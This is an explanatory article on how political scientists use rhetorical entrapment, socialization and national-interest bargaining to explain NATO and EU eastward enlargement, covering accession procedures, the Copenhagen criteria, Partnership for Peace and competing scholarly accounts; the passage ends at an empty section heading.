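# Rhetorical entrapment and socialization as explanations for NATO and EU enlargement

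## How NATO and the EU opened to Central and Eastern Europe

Political scientists have used rhetorical entrapment and socialization to explain the eastward enlargement of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) and the European Union (EU) after the Cold War. Ten European states, the United States and Canada founded NATO, a military alliance, in 1949. The EU, an economic and political union, began in 1957 as the six-member European Economic Community and took its present name in 1993. Neither had a member from the Soviet bloc when communist rule there collapsed in 1989. Fourteen formerly communist states have since joined NATO and eleven have joined the EU, although many existing members had been reluctant to admit them.

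A member is rhetorically entrapped when it cannot openly oppose a step without contradicting principles it has publicly endorsed. For instance, a government that has long praised a Europe open to all democracies will find it awkward to turn a democracy away. Socialization is the process by which actors adopt a community's norms, either by learning to play the expected role or by coming to believe in the norms. Other scholars explain NATO and EU enlargement by national interest and bargaining power.

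### What membership gives and costs

NATO mainly offers its members protection. Under Article 5 of its founding document, *The North Atlantic Treaty* (1949), the members treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. Each must assist the victim but chooses how, taking "such action as it deems necessary". Admitting a country therefore gives the existing members another territory to defend. It also gives the newcomer a say in an alliance that decides by consensus. Under Article 3, members also undertake to maintain their own capacity to resist attack. *Partnership For Peace* (1994), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, listed the likely high cost of bringing new members' forces near to NATO standards among the obstacles to expansion.

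EU membership affects daily life more than NATO membership does. The EU's *What is enlargement?* lists benefits such as access to the single market, more funding and investment, and the freedom of citizens to live, study or work in any member state. Member states also vote on EU law.

Much of the cost falls on the common budget. In the 1990s, about 80 percent of that budget went to two policies: the Common Agricultural Policy, which supports farmers, and the structural policies, which pay for development in poorer regions. The eastern candidates were both poor and agricultural. *The Community Trap* (2001), in which Frank Schimmelfennig applied the idea of rhetorical entrapment to the EU's decision, cites an estimate that their economies equaled only 3 percent of the EU's gross national product, while their productive land equaled 44 percent of the EU's and their farm output 30 percent. If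 the EU had left both policies unchanged, its budget would have had to grow by between a fifth and two thirds, depending on the scenario. Reforming the policies instead meant smaller payments to the farmers and regions already receiving money.

### Why one member can block an admission

NATO and the EU each admit a state only if every existing member agrees. Article 10 of the North Atlantic Treaty lets the parties invite, "by unanimous agreement", any other European state in a position to further the treaty's principles and contribute to the security of the North Atlantic area. Under Article 237 of the 1957 *Treaty establishing the European Economic Community*, any European state could apply, and the Council, where the member governments sit, decided unanimously. Under Article 49 of the Treaty on European Union, which now governs accession, the Council must still act unanimously, the European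 Parliament must consent by a majority of all its members, and the applicant must respect the Union's founding values and be committed to promoting them (European Union, 2016).

These clauses are the written part of each organization's membership norm, the written or unwritten rule that determines which states are entitled to join. Read strictly, the clauses entitle no state to admission. A European state that respects the EU's values has a right to apply to the EU, but it has no such right at NATO, where the members issue the invitations. Much of the scholarly dispute is about whether the members had nonetheless come to owe admission to the states that fitted the description.

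To admit a state, the members of NATO or the EU must agree unanimously, and each must then ratify the decision. NATO's procedure is the shorter of the two, and its *Enlargement and Article 10* (2024) divides it into seven steps. An invited state holds two sessions of talks with a NATO team, the first on political and military questions, the second on resources, security, law and its share of the common budget. It then sends a letter of intent with a timetable for reforms, some of which may continue after it has joined. The allies sign an accession protocol, in effect an amendment to the treaty, and each ratifies it by its own rules. The United States needs a two-thirds majority in the Senate, while the British government needs no formal parliamentary vote. Once all have ratified, the Secretary General invites the state to accede. The state completes its own national procedure and becomes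 a member when it deposits its accession papers with the US State Department.

One or two hesitant members can lengthen that timetable, as Finland and Sweden show. Both applied to join NATO on 18 May 2022. Finland joined on 4 April 2023, but Sweden, whose bid Hungary and Türkiye at first opposed, had to wait until 7 March 2024.

### The EU's steps, from association to ratification

The first step toward EU membership for the states of Central and Eastern Europe was association, a treaty relationship that gives trade access and cooperation but no membership or vote. Article 237 did not require this step. The Community concluded association treaties under Article 238, which, like Article 237, required unanimity and covered agreements with any non-member country, European or not.

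The state then submits its application to the Council, which asks the European Commission, the EU's executive, for an opinion. The European Parliament describes the next steps under present practice in *The Enlargement of the Union*. If the opinion is favourable, the European Council, which brings together the heads of state or government, may grant the applicant candidate status by unanimous decision. The Council then decides, also unanimously, whether to open negotiations.

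The two sides negotiate over the *acquis communautaire*, the whole body of EU law, which is divided into more than thirty policy chapters. The Commission screens the candidate's laws chapter by chapter and recommends either opening talks at once or setting conditions first. The member governments must agree unanimously to open a chapter, or a cluster of chapters, and again to close it provisionally. A government with a grievance therefore has many chances to stop the process, most of them too technical to attract much public notice.

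When both sides have closed every negotiating chapter, they write the terms into an accession treaty, together with any transitional periods and safeguards. The European Parliament must consent and the Council must approve unanimously before anyone signs. Every member state and the candidate then ratify the treaty by parliamentary vote or referendum. The European Commission explains in *Steps towards joining* that between signature and entry, the future member may speak in EU bodies but not vote.

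Poland, for example, joined the EU more than twelve years after signing its association agreement on 16 December 1991. It applied for membership on 5 April 1994, according to a table of dates from ITCILO, the International Labour Organization's training centre. The Commission delivered its opinion in the summer of 1997, negotiations opened in March 1998, and Poland joined on 1 May 2004.

### The association agreements and the Copenhagen criteria

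The Community proposed association to its eastern neighbours in early 1990, without mentioning future membership. *General Provisions of the Europe (Association) Agreements*, by Kawecka-Wyrzykowska and Meisel, dates the start of formal talks with Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia to December 1990. Ten states eventually concluded Europe Agreements. According to *The Enlargement of the European Union*, a 1994 report by the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, the Polish and Hungarian agreements were of unlimited duration with a ten-year transition, and provided for regular political dialogue up to the highest level and free trade in industrial goods with a few exceptions.

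The exceptions hurt the eastern economies because, as Schimmelfennig points out, they covered agriculture, textiles, coal, iron and steel, the sectors in which those economies could compete. The Community also kept the right to impose antidumping and safeguard measures. The negotiators settled on a formula that recognised membership as the associated state's final objective, but not as the Community's.

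It did so eighteen months after the first signatures. Meeting in Copenhagen on 21 and 22 June 1993, the European Council (1993) agreed that the associated countries that so desired "shall become members of the European Union". The leaders attached conditions, now known as the Copenhagen criteria. A candidate must have:

- institutions stable enough to secure democratic government, the rule of law, respect for human rights and fair treatment of minorities;
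- a working market economy, strong enough to withstand competition inside the Union;
- the ability to take on the obligations of membership, including the aims of political, economic and monetary union.

This is conditionality, the practice of offering membership or another reward only if a candidate meets stated conditions. The leaders gave no date and no numerical thresholds, so the members still decided when a candidate had done enough. The leaders also listed the Union's capacity to absorb new members while keeping up the momentum of integration as a consideration, and candidates could do little about that. A government that wanted to slow enlargement could find many grounds for delay in the text, but it could no longer easily say that the EU had never meant to admit these countries.

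The promise also made association more important than it had been in 1990, because the leaders had addressed the promise to "associated countries" as a group. The Baltic states were not yet in that group in June 1993, but the leaders set a Europe Agreement with them as a later objective. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania signed their agreements in June 1995 and applied for membership by the end of that year.

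### Partnership for Peace

NATO's first eastern arrangement was the North Atlantic Cooperation Council, a forum for consultation created in 1991. NATO's leaders said explicitly that former Warsaw Pact states could not use it as a stepping stone to membership. According to the Congressional Research Service, they wanted to stay out of instability to the east and to keep untried partners from diluting the alliance's military effectiveness. Some eastern governments complained that the consultations were often no more than seminars.

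Partnership for Peace, which the United States proposed and the allies adopted at their Brussels summit of 10 and 11 January 1994, went further. A state joined by signing a common framework document. It then submitted a paper setting out the steps it would take and the forces it could offer, and worked out an individual programme with NATO. The framework document committed partners to open defence budgets, democratic control of their armed forces, and joint training for peacekeeping and rescue missions. Partners also funded their own participation. A partner that perceived a direct threat to its territory, independence or security could call for consultations. This right resembled what members owe one another under Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty but fell well short of the defence commitment in Article 5.

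The programme cost the allies little. American officials estimated NATO's costs for 1994 at $14 million, of which the United States would pay a quarter, while Poland expected its own participation to cost $22 million a year. By 3 August 1994 twenty-two states had signed up, including Russia, Uzbekistan, Sweden and Finland. Sweden and Finland did not then intend to use the programme to join NATO.

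In its invitation to the programme, NATO declared that active participation would play "an important role" in the alliance's evolutionary process of expansion. But the allies promised membership to no partner and did not treat the framework document as a list of conditions that would earn an invitation. In September 1995 they published the *Study on NATO Enlargement*, which came closer to such a list. Under its terms, aspirants should have a functioning democracy based on a market economy, treat minorities fairly, commit to settling conflicts peacefully, maintain democratic civil-military relations, and be able and willing to contribute to NATO operations. In July 1997 the allies invited Czechia, Hungary and Poland to begin accession talks.

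### The admissions, 1999 to 2024

| Date | Club | States admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March 1999 | NATO | Czechia, Hungary, Poland |
| 29 March 2004 | NATO | Bulgaria, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia |
| 1 May 2004 | EU | Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia |
| 1 January 2007 | EU | Bulgaria, Romania |
| 1 April 2009 | NATO | Albania, Croatia |
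| 1 July 2013 | EU | Croatia |
| 5 June 2017 | NATO | Montenegro |
| 27 March 2020 | NATO | North Macedonia |
| 4 April 2023 | NATO | Finland |
| 7 March 2024 | NATO | Sweden |

NATO doubled over these years, from 16 members to 32. The EU grew from 15 members to 28, then fell to 27 when Britain left in 2020.

### The puzzle and two families of answer

By early 1994 the EU and NATO both had working arrangements with Central and Eastern Europe that stopped short of membership. The EU's association agreements opened eastern markets to Western firms while protecting Western industries that feared competition. They gave the associated countries no share of the farm budget and no votes in the Council. Partnership for Peace gave NATO military contacts across the former Soviet bloc without any new defence commitment. President Mitterrand of France also proposed a "European Confederation", his prime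 minister Balladur proposed a "Stability Pact", and several people suggested forms of "membership light" that left out the expensive policies. Of the Community's twelve members, only Britain, Denmark and Germany wanted an early and firm commitment to enlargement. Any of the other nine could have refused to go beyond association, but none did.

Leuffen, Dimitrova and colleagues (2024), in *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis*, write that material interests alone would lead one to expect NATO to stop at Partnership for Peace and the EU at association. They add that other specialists, including Christina Schneider and Milada Vachudova, disagree. Enlargement is much less puzzling if the existing members gained more than they lost by granting full membership, or if the members that gained could compensate those that lost.

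That disagreement is between two families of theory. Rationalists start from interests. Schimmelfennig takes one rationalist theory, Andrew Moravcsik's liberal intergovernmentalism, as his main rival. In this theory, governments form their preferences largely from domestic economic interests and then bargain, and the terms favour whoever needs the agreement least. A member that expects to lose from an enlargement may still consent, either because the winners compensate it or because they credibly threaten to go ahead without it and being left out would leave it worse off than giving in.

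Constructivists start from identity and norms. They argue that a state's interests are shaped partly by the community it belongs to, and that governments often ask what a state like theirs ought to do before they ask what it would gain. In this view, an international organisation formally represents a community with shared values, and outsiders who come to share those values have a claim to membership.

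Rationalists and constructivists differ most clearly over how much shared democratic values matter for admission. For rationalists, these values are at best a necessary condition. They make a newcomer easier to work with, but they are not enough to get it admitted. Constructivists consider them both necessary and sufficient. The two views make different predictions about a poor, well-governed democracy whose entry would leave existing members worse off, with nobody offering to compensate them. Rationalists expect such a state to remain an associate or partner, while constructivists expect it to be admitted.

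Schimmelfennig draws on both. He accepts that most governments judged eastern enlargement by whether it benefited them, and argues that its supporters won through rhetorical action, the strategic use of arguments based on a community's norms to advance one's own interests.

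## How rhetorical entrapment is supposed to work

### The suasion game

Schimmelfennig starts from a negotiation that the supporters of enlargement could not win by bargaining. He calls it a suasion game, a term from game theory for a situation in which one side does best by cooperating whatever the other side does, so the other side can offer as little as it likes.

In a simplified version of the bargaining, the brakemen (the member states that wanted to delay) offer either association or full membership, and the candidates and the drivers (the members that wanted an early commitment) decide whether to accept. Candidates and drivers prefer membership to association, and association to no arrangement. The brakemen like association best, because it brings them trade without the costs of enlargement. Since the others do better to accept either offer, the brakemen offer association and the others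 take it. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, because neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

A credible threat could have changed this outcome, but in Schimmelfennig's view nobody could make one. The candidates would have hurt themselves more than the Community by closing their markets. They could hardly threaten to let their countries fall into chaos, since their governments were trying to prevent it. Germany and Britain could not threaten to form a separate union with the east, because they had far more at stake in the existing one. The candidates and their supporters were left with moral appeals.

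Rhetorical action gives the brakemen, the member states resisting enlargement, another potential loss to consider. If offering association instead of membership makes them look like hypocrites, they lose credibility with their partners. Once that loss outweighs what they expect to lose from enlargement, they stop resisting, although they like enlargement no better than before.

### From public commitment to silence

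Rhetorical entrapment depends on governments being what Schimmelfennig calls weakly socialized. They belong to a community, share its basic values and want those values to spread. But the values do not determine what they want in a given negotiation, where they often pursue conflicting material interests. Shaming would be unnecessary if a government had fully absorbed the norm, since it would admit a qualified candidate anyway, and would have no effect on a government with no attachment to the community.

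Weakly socialized governments face a standard of legitimacy, the shared values and rules by which the community judges members' positions. The standard determines who belongs, what members owe one another and which aims they may pursue. These governments treat it much as a firm treats the law, as an external constraint that they can also use. They have to give reasons for what they want, and a government whose interests happen to fit the standard gains what Schimmelfennig calls cheap legitimacy. Germany, for example, wanted stable neighbours and could ask for them in the name of European unity. A government that wanted delay to protect a costly farm lobby had no equally respectable argument.

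For shaming to work, the reluctant governments must have endorsed the standard in public before the dispute began, whether or not they meant it. During the Cold War, western leaders could praise a Europe open to all its peoples while giving up almost nothing, because the eastern states were in no position to apply. After 1989, acting on those words meant sharing money and votes with new members.

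Supporters of enlargement can then point to inconsistencies between what a government has said and what it does, or between what it says now and what it said at another time or about another country. In the association talks, for instance, the Central Europeans asked why the Community had put a future-membership clause in its agreements with Greece and Turkey in the early 1960s but was resisting one in theirs.

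Exposure of this kind shames a government that sincerely believes in the norm into correcting itself. A government that endorsed the norm for convenience fears for its reputation instead, since partners who have caught it using principles cynically have less reason to listen the next time it invokes them. Schimmelfennig relies on reputation to enforce the norm because no court could order the EU to admit a qualified democracy, and enlargement had too little public support for any government to fear losing an election by opposing it.

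In the last step, the brakeman stops objecting and lets the decision pass without having changed its mind. Entrapment therefore differs from persuasion, although the speakers may well be trying to persuade. *From association to membership* (2009) summarizes the part of Schimmelfennig's 2003 book that extends the argument to NATO. In that summary, speakers use arguments to win over both their audience and their opponents, but the reluctant members merely acquiesce in the end.

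Schimmelfennig concedes that he has no direct proof that worries about credibility influenced anyone, and that the most important sign of entrapment will often be something nobody said. But a government may also keep quiet because it does not care much, has already won a concession elsewhere, or expects someone else to object. Stronger evidence would be a government that says nothing publicly against the goal of enlargement but fights hard over every detail that costs it money. Schimmelfennig believes that the EU's brakemen behaved in this way.

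### How a brakeman can answer

Schimmelfennig identifies three ways a brakeman can argue back under this sort of pressure. It can challenge the norm behind the argument for admission, the speaker making the argument, or the claim that the norm covers the case.

Disputing the norm outright is the most dangerous response. A member that said the EU was never meant for all of Europe's democracies would reject the values on which its own membership rests and admit that its earlier speeches were empty. Accepting the norm but invoking a competing one is safer. In the EU, members usually invoked "deepening", the idea that the Union should complete its own integration before it took in more members. This argument was respectable, and it worked well against Britain because many people suspected its Conservative governments of wanting a larger Union in order to have a looser one. It did not work against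 Germany or the Commission, which had asked for both deepening and enlargement from the start.

The suspicion about Britain is also an example of discrediting a speaker by showing that a principle hides a selfish plan. But a norm has many possible advocates, and discrediting some of them does not defeat the argument if another with a clean reputation makes it. A brakeman might cast doubt on Slovakia's government under Vladimír Mečiar, whose democratic credentials were weak, but could do little to discredit Václav Havel, the former dissident who had become Czechoslovakia's president.

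Finally, the brakeman can accept both the norm and the speaker but deny that the norm fits the case, because the candidate is not really European, not really democratic or not yet ready. In the early 1990s the candidates were indeed not ready. But the drivers wanted a promise of future membership rather than immediate admission, and a country's present failings are a poor reason for refusing to say that it may join once it has overcome them. Saying "not yet" also implies that the candidate should be admitted once it is ready, so the brakeman has made another public commitment and will need a new objection when the candidate reforms.

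Governments that push for enlargement are also constrained by the need to justify their position. Schimmelfennig draws on the political theorist Jon Elster's point that public argument must look both impartial and consistent. A government that wants to admit one favoured neighbour has to cite a principle, and the principle will usually cover other countries as well. In 1997 Denmark, Italy and Sweden, which favoured different candidates, found it easiest to argue that the EU should open talks with all of them.

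### When the pressure should work

In the debate that Leuffen and colleagues published, Schimmelfennig groups several of the conditions for success under the strength of the community. The shared norm must be clear and internally consistent, or the brakemen will be able to reinterpret it. The members must be committed to the community, and the norm must apply to the subject under negotiation.

In his 2003 book, Schimmelfennig argues that shaming works best on what he calls constitutive issues, those that touch the basic purpose of the community. Few issues are more constitutive than who may join. A dispute over steel quotas is hard to present as a test of what Europe stands for, so governments settle it by interest and bargaining power. Enlargement is therefore an easy case for the theory. If entrapment failed there, it would be unlikely to work in trade or fisheries policy.

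Publicity should help entrapment, because a government can defend a selfish position more comfortably behind closed doors, but the effect depends heavily on the audience. Leuffen asks whether more public attention might stir up nationalism and opposition to enlargement, and Schimmelfennig agrees that governments under strong pressure at home are harder to shame in Brussels. Antoaneta Dimitrova, another contributor, adds that entrapment also requires leaders to draw some of their legitimacy at home from the same values. A prime minister whose voters applaud defiance of the EU loses little by looking inconsistent in Brussels.

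The candidate must also meet the standard. The drivers can shame a member much more easily for turning away a stable democracy than a doubtful one, and each of the candidate's failings gives the brakemen a legitimate reason to wait. This condition makes the theory easier to test. It would count against the theory if a committed liberal democracy vetoed a well-qualified candidate for reasons unrelated to shared norms and faced no visible consequences.

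With so many conditions, a defender of the theory could explain away any failure by saying that one of them was missing. To avoid this, researchers have to measure the conditions separately from the result. For example, they can't use a government's veto as evidence that it lacked commitment to the community.

### Would a far-sighted government avoid the trap?

Schimmelfennig describes entrapment as a series of small steps. The drivers ask for a friendly sentence in a treaty preamble, then for a general promise, then for preparations. Each request is easy to grant at the time, but each agreement makes a later refusal look worse. An obvious objection is that a government that could see where the steps were leading would refuse the first request, while refusing was still easy.

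This invented example uses numbers chosen to show how the objection might fail. A candidate will join at the fifth of five steps unless a brakeman refuses earlier. If the candidate joins, the brakeman loses 4 units on its own scale for comparing lost subsidies with lost reputation. If the brakeman refuses at the first step, it loses 1 unit, and the loss grows by one unit at each later step because it has more promises to break.

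The brakeman also cares less about distant losses than immediate ones. Its discount factor is 0.67, so a loss one step away counts 67 percent as much as the same loss now. At the first step, accession is four steps away, so the loss of 4 it would bring counts as 4 × 0.67⁴, or about 0.8.

| Step | Cost of refusing now | Cost of accession, discounted | Cost of accession, undiscounted |
|---|---|---|---|
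| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.8 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

At every step the brakeman loses less by agreeing than by refusing, so it agrees five times and ends up with an accession it never wanted. If it did not discount future losses, it would refuse at the first step, because it would lose 1 by refusing and 4 by agreeing.

A government that discounts future losses can be trapped even if it knows the whole table in advance. Suppose it considers agreeing now and refusing later. Seen from the first step, it would lose about 1.3, 1.3, 1.2 or 1.0 by refusing at step two, three, four or five. All of these are worse than the 0.8 it expects to lose by going along to the end. The objection therefore confuses two meanings of "far-sighted", foresight and patience. Patience, a readiness to treat a loss ten years away almost as seriously as one today, is what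 keeps a government out of the trap. With these numbers, the dividing line is a discount factor of about 0.71.

A factor of 0.67 is not absurdly low. If the steps were three years apart, it would reduce the weight of a loss by about an eighth for each year of delay. Ministers who expect to be out of office by the time a candidate joins may discount more heavily than that. Doubt has the same effect as impatience, since a perfectly patient government that saw a one-in-three chance of the process collapsing between any two steps would arrive at nearly the same figures. This fits Schimmelfennig's observation that the brakemen found it easier to consent because they did not expect to have to honour the commitment for a long time.

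However, impatience explains only the first agreement. If refusing always cost 1, the brakeman would agree at the first step, where accession counts as 0.8, and refuse at the second, where it counts as 1.2. The candidate would be left with something like association. The theory therefore depends on credibility costs rising with each commitment, and showing entrapment requires evidence that they did.

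The table also assumes that the government has no past statements to live up to, whereas the real brakemen had decades of speeches about a united Europe behind them. Adding 4 to every penalty for refusing, to represent those speeches, would raise the penalty at the first step to 5, and even a government that did not discount at all would then agree. To avoid entrapment, earlier governments would have had to watch their words in the 1960s, when hardly anyone was planning for the end of the Soviet bloc.

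The objection is therefore strong when a government is patient, has made few past promises and has no doubt that accession will follow, but weak when it is impatient, doubts that accession will follow or has a long record of pro-European speeches. "Trap" is a slightly misleading word for some of these cases, since a government that knows everything in the table and still agrees is deliberately leaving the consequences to its successors.

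### Strategic and sincere entrapment

In Schimmelfennig's account, pressure from others holds governments to their arguments, while Ulrich Sedelmeier, who has studied the same enlargement since the late 1990s, thinks governments bind themselves. As Leuffen and colleagues summarize the difference, Schimmelfennig's policymakers keep their word because they fear what others will think, whereas Sedelmeier's use their arguments sincerely. After talking for years about a shared responsibility toward the east, they come to accept it, and they keep their word because breaking it would offend their own sense of who they are.

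These accounts predict the same public speeches and, in most cases, the same decision, but they predict different private behavior. If governments comply only because others are watching, they should try to escape the commitment whenever they think nobody will notice, and complain about it in confidential meetings. If they have entrapped themselves, the sense of obligation should also appear in private papers, including those of officials who had nobody to impress. The evidence to distinguish the accounts therefore has to come from memoirs, internal records and interviews rather than declared policy.

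Sedelmeier regards the disagreement as fairly minor. He credits the strategic version with the practical advantage of assuming less about what people think, and so giving clearer predictions for other enlargements. But the choice matters for how long the pressure lasts. A government that fears disapproval can change course as soon as its critics lose interest or influence, while a sincere believer would probably hold on longer.

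### Promises that changed their meaning

Fierke and Wiener (1999), in *Constructing institutional interests*, trace the obligation to promises that western states made during the Cold War. They draw on speech act theory, which holds that some utterances are actions as well as descriptions. A person who says "I do" at a wedding is getting married, and a person who makes a promise takes on an obligation. The meaning of such an act depends on its context, so the same promise can come to mean something else when circumstances change.

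Their main example is the Helsinki Final Act, which states on both sides of the Iron Curtain signed in 1975. The West did not consider it legally binding, but a 1976 article in NATO's own magazine described a strong moral obligation to fulfil its promises. Dissidents in Poland and Czechoslovakia soon compared how their governments treated them with the human rights provisions those governments had signed. Fierke and Wiener call this holding up a mirror. Western leaders encouraged it. In 1983 Lord Carrington wrote that the West had "a historical duty" to uphold the eastern peoples' right to freedom.

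After 1989 many of the dissidents became ministers and presidents, and they began to hold the West to its own stated values. Havel told NATO's council in 1991 that western support had inspired people in the east for decades, so the West bore "a tremendous responsibility" toward them. In Fierke and Wiener's terms, the promise had turned into a threat. If the West did nothing, the new democracies might slide into disorder, and the EU and NATO could no longer claim to embody the values that had won the Cold War.

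This account covers NATO more easily than one that relies on the EU's treaties. NATO had no equivalent of the EU's body of law, which had long invited other Europeans to join, so Fierke and Wiener look for norms that the two organizations shared. They also show how a step meant to delay enlargement could encourage it. NATO set up Partnership for Peace partly to put off a decision that would alarm Russia. Poland's defence minister, Piotr Kołodziejczyk, promptly described the programme as the best route to full integration in the alliance. NATO had then promised membership to its eastern partners and genuine partnership to Russia, and the two promises were hard to reconcile.

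Fierke and Wiener differ from Schimmelfennig over whether interests change. In Schimmelfennig's account, a brakeman (a member state opposed to enlargement) keeps the same interests throughout but finds it too damaging to state them openly. Fierke and Wiener argue that the organizations' own interests change, because an organization depends on others to recognize it as what it claims to be. By the mid-1990s, they argue, enlarging had become part of remaining "the West".

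Fierke and Wiener's argument is better at explaining why western leaders felt they owed the east something than why they felt they owed it membership, since a promise to respect human rights doesn't include a promise of membership. Fierke and Wiener also cite more specific commitments, including the invitation in the EU's treaties, the Copenhagen summit's promise and Partnership for Peace. But the last two date from 1993 and 1994, when governments were already arguing about enlargement, so they are partly what a theory of enlargement has to explain.

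### Duty toward kin

In *Why Expand?*, Helene Sjursen (2001) objects to the idea of entrapment itself. To say that the EU was trapped is to assume that it did not really want to enlarge, and she sees this as a leftover from theories that define every government as selfish. She proposes to set motives aside and examine the reasons people gave for enlargement because, she argues, a policy needs reasons its audience will accept as legitimate.

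She sorts these reasons into three kinds. Pragmatic reasons appeal to practical benefits, such as more trade or greater security. Ethical-political reasons appeal to the values of a particular community and to what its members owe one another. Moral reasons appeal to rights that anyone could claim, whatever their community.

She considers pragmatic reasons too weak to explain the decision. An unofficial Commission estimate from the early 1990s put the budget cost of admitting Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia at 80 billion ECU, the EU's unit of account, when the whole budget was 70 billion. The EU could have gained most of the trade benefits by extending only its internal market. When the Commission added a section on the benefits of enlargement to its 2000 report, she reports, officials explained that they wanted the candidates to believe in the EU's commitment. She concludes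 that if there was a hidden agenda, it was not a calculation of usefulness.

Moral reasons fall short for a different reason, because universal rights don't determine which countries belong in the EU. If respect for democracy and human rights were enough, Sjursen observes, there would be little reason to keep out Canada. That leaves ethical-political reasons, which she finds throughout the EU's statements on Central and Eastern Europe, where it describes enlargement as overcoming a division and bringing back a part of "us". She calls this a kinship-based duty. She kept this conclusion when the study appeared as a journal article (Sjursen 2002).

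Turkey is Sjursen's contrasting case. EU speakers described Prague as the heart of Europe but Istanbul as a crossroads of civilizations, and they recommended closer ties with Turkey because they saw it as an important strategic partner. Sjursen thinks this helps to explain why the EU gave Turkey less priority. The comparison is suggestive, but Turkey also differed in its human rights record, size, relative poverty and dispute with Greece over Cyprus, all of which Sjursen mentions. Schimmelfennig would also expect a country with a worse democratic record to wait longer, so the Turkish case alone can't show whether kinship or liberal norms explain the difference. A better test would compare two equally democratic candidates, only one of which the members regarded as family.

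Spain shows how hard it is to separate duty from entrapment. It stood to lose money from enlargement, but according to Sjursen its authorities considered a veto morally unacceptable because Spain had once been in the candidates' position. They could have been acting from a sincere sense of duty, but they could equally have been concerned about how it would look for a country that had benefited from joining to keep others out.

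### Rhetorical coercion

Ronald Krebs and Patrick Thaddeus Jackson (2007), in *Twisting Tongues and Twisting Arms*, try to avoid the question of sincerity. A researcher can observe which arguments people made in public, which replies they attempted and which replies their audience would tolerate, but never whether a minister believes an argument. Krebs and Jackson define rhetorical coercion as leaving an opponent without any reply that the audience would accept. The opponent then gives way, and the explanation does not depend on whether it was ashamed, afraid or secretly relieved.

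They divide a political claim into a frame, which defines the kind of issue at stake, and an implication, which is what should follow from it. An opponent can contest either one. "Enlargement is about healing Europe's division" is a frame, and "so Poland should be promised membership" is an implication. The brakemen who talked about deepening accepted most of the frame and contested the implication. Their position was weak because they had already agreed about what was at stake.

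Krebs and Jackson's example comes from Israel, where the Druze, an Arabic-speaking minority whose men are liable for conscription, argued that their military service entitled them to equal treatment. Jewish Israeli politicians had long linked service to full citizenship, so they could not easily deny the link. Arab citizens who did not serve could not make the same argument.

Krebs and Jackson set motives aside, which avoids a difficulty in Schimmelfennig's theory. He too holds that the true motives behind a speech are irrelevant to an analysis of its effects. But the prospect of losing credibility constrains a government only if the government fears it, so his explanation still depends on what governments had in mind. Krebs and Jackson must instead establish what the audience would have accepted without looking at how the dispute ended. Otherwise any reply that failed will count as one the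 audience would not tolerate, and the explanation becomes circular. One way to check is to see whether the same audience had accepted the same kind of reply in an earlier dispute.

### Where the norms come from

All of these accounts depend on an audience that takes the norms seriously. Thomas Risse, writing in Leuffen and colleagues, considers this the under-theorized part of Schimmelfennig's argument. He asks where the community's values and their legitimacy come from if governments are rational and self-interested. Shaming can succeed only if at least some influential members of the audience believe that the values are right. If everyone were a cynic, no one would have reason to avoid the others' disapproval, except perhaps while they mistook one another for believers.

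Schimmelfennig partly answers this in his reply to Risse and the other contributors, where he maintains that a government need not believe in the norms, provided it wants the community's respect. That explains how such a government can be entrapped, but it presupposes a community whose respect depends on the norms. His 2001 article also describes how the values took shape after the Second World War, when federalist congresses called for a union of democratic states that could keep the peace and resist dictatorship. This explains the norm's content but not why people still felt bound by it forty years later, when following it had become expensive.

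The gap matters more because the norm has changed over time. In his reply, Schimmelfennig cites Daniel Thomas's finding that the EU's liberal democratic membership norm became established only gradually from the 1960s and lost consensus support after 2005. A theory that takes the standard of legitimacy as given can explain how governments used it against one another in the 1990s, but predicting when such a standard will form or how long it will last requires a separate account of why people believe in it.

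## The bargaining explanation of enlargement

In *National Interests, State Power, and EU Enlargement*, Andrew Moravcsik and Milada Anna Vachudova (2003) argue that national interest explains eastern enlargement. If they are right, the origin of the EU's norms matters much less. They wrote just after eight post-communist states had concluded their accession talks. In their account, the existing members expected to gain in the long run, the candidates expected to gain far more, and the two sides bargained over the terms as members and candidates had in every earlier round.

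### Why the side that gains most concedes most

Their argument starts from how well each government would do if the talks failed. A government that would do nearly as well without an agreement can hold out for better terms, while one that would do much worse concedes on each disputed point rather than risk losing the whole agreement. This unequal need for agreement is called asymmetrical interdependence. The government that needs agreement less can win concessions without threatening sanctions or force, and such threats play almost no part in EU bargaining.

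The candidates needed enlargement much more than the members did. Moravcsik and Vachudova cite a forecast that enlargement would eventually bring the 15 existing members about €10 billion and the new members between €23 billion and €50 billion. Since the candidates' combined economies were about a twentieth the size of the members', their forecast gain was at least forty times larger in proportion to output.

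As a result, the country with the most to gain often feels that it has negotiated badly. In the 1950s a Dutch foreign minister proposed the customs union that became the core of the Treaty of Rome, and the Netherlands gained more from it per head than any other founder. It also made the largest concessions, and Dutch politicians attacked the treaty fiercely, although they could never realistically have refused to ratify it. Until the last moment France might really have refused, and it got almost everything it wanted.

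Later entrants had similar experiences. Britain was relatively poor when it joined in 1973 but became a large net contributor to the budget. Ireland, Denmark, Greece and Spain accepted farm arrangements that suited their own producers poorly. Sweden, Finland and Austria originally wanted better access to the market with fewer obligations, but eventually became full members.

In a longer working paper with the same title, Moravcsik and Vachudova compare the economic weight of the applicants in each round.

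| Round | Applicants | Their GNP as a share of the members' GNP | Their GNP per head as a share of the members' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | Britain, Denmark, Ireland | 20% | 79% |
| 1981 | Greece | 2% | 48% |
| 1986 | Portugal, Spain | 7% | 42% |
| 1995 | Austria, Finland, Sweden | 8% | 115% |
| Eastern round, five candidates | Czechia, Estonia, Hungary, Poland, Slovenia | 3% | 20% |
| Eastern round, twelve candidates | The same five with Bulgaria, Cyprus, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Romania, Slovakia | 5% | 14% |

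The eastern candidates' combined GNP was about as large relative to the EU's as Mexico's is to that of the United States. Moravcsik and Vachudova rely mainly on these shares of total GNP, which indicate how little the members needed the candidates' markets. But income per head matters more for the budget. The 1995 entrants were richer than the existing members and could be expected to be net contributors, while the eastern candidates were much poorer than any earlier entrants and would be net recipients.

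### The price of entry

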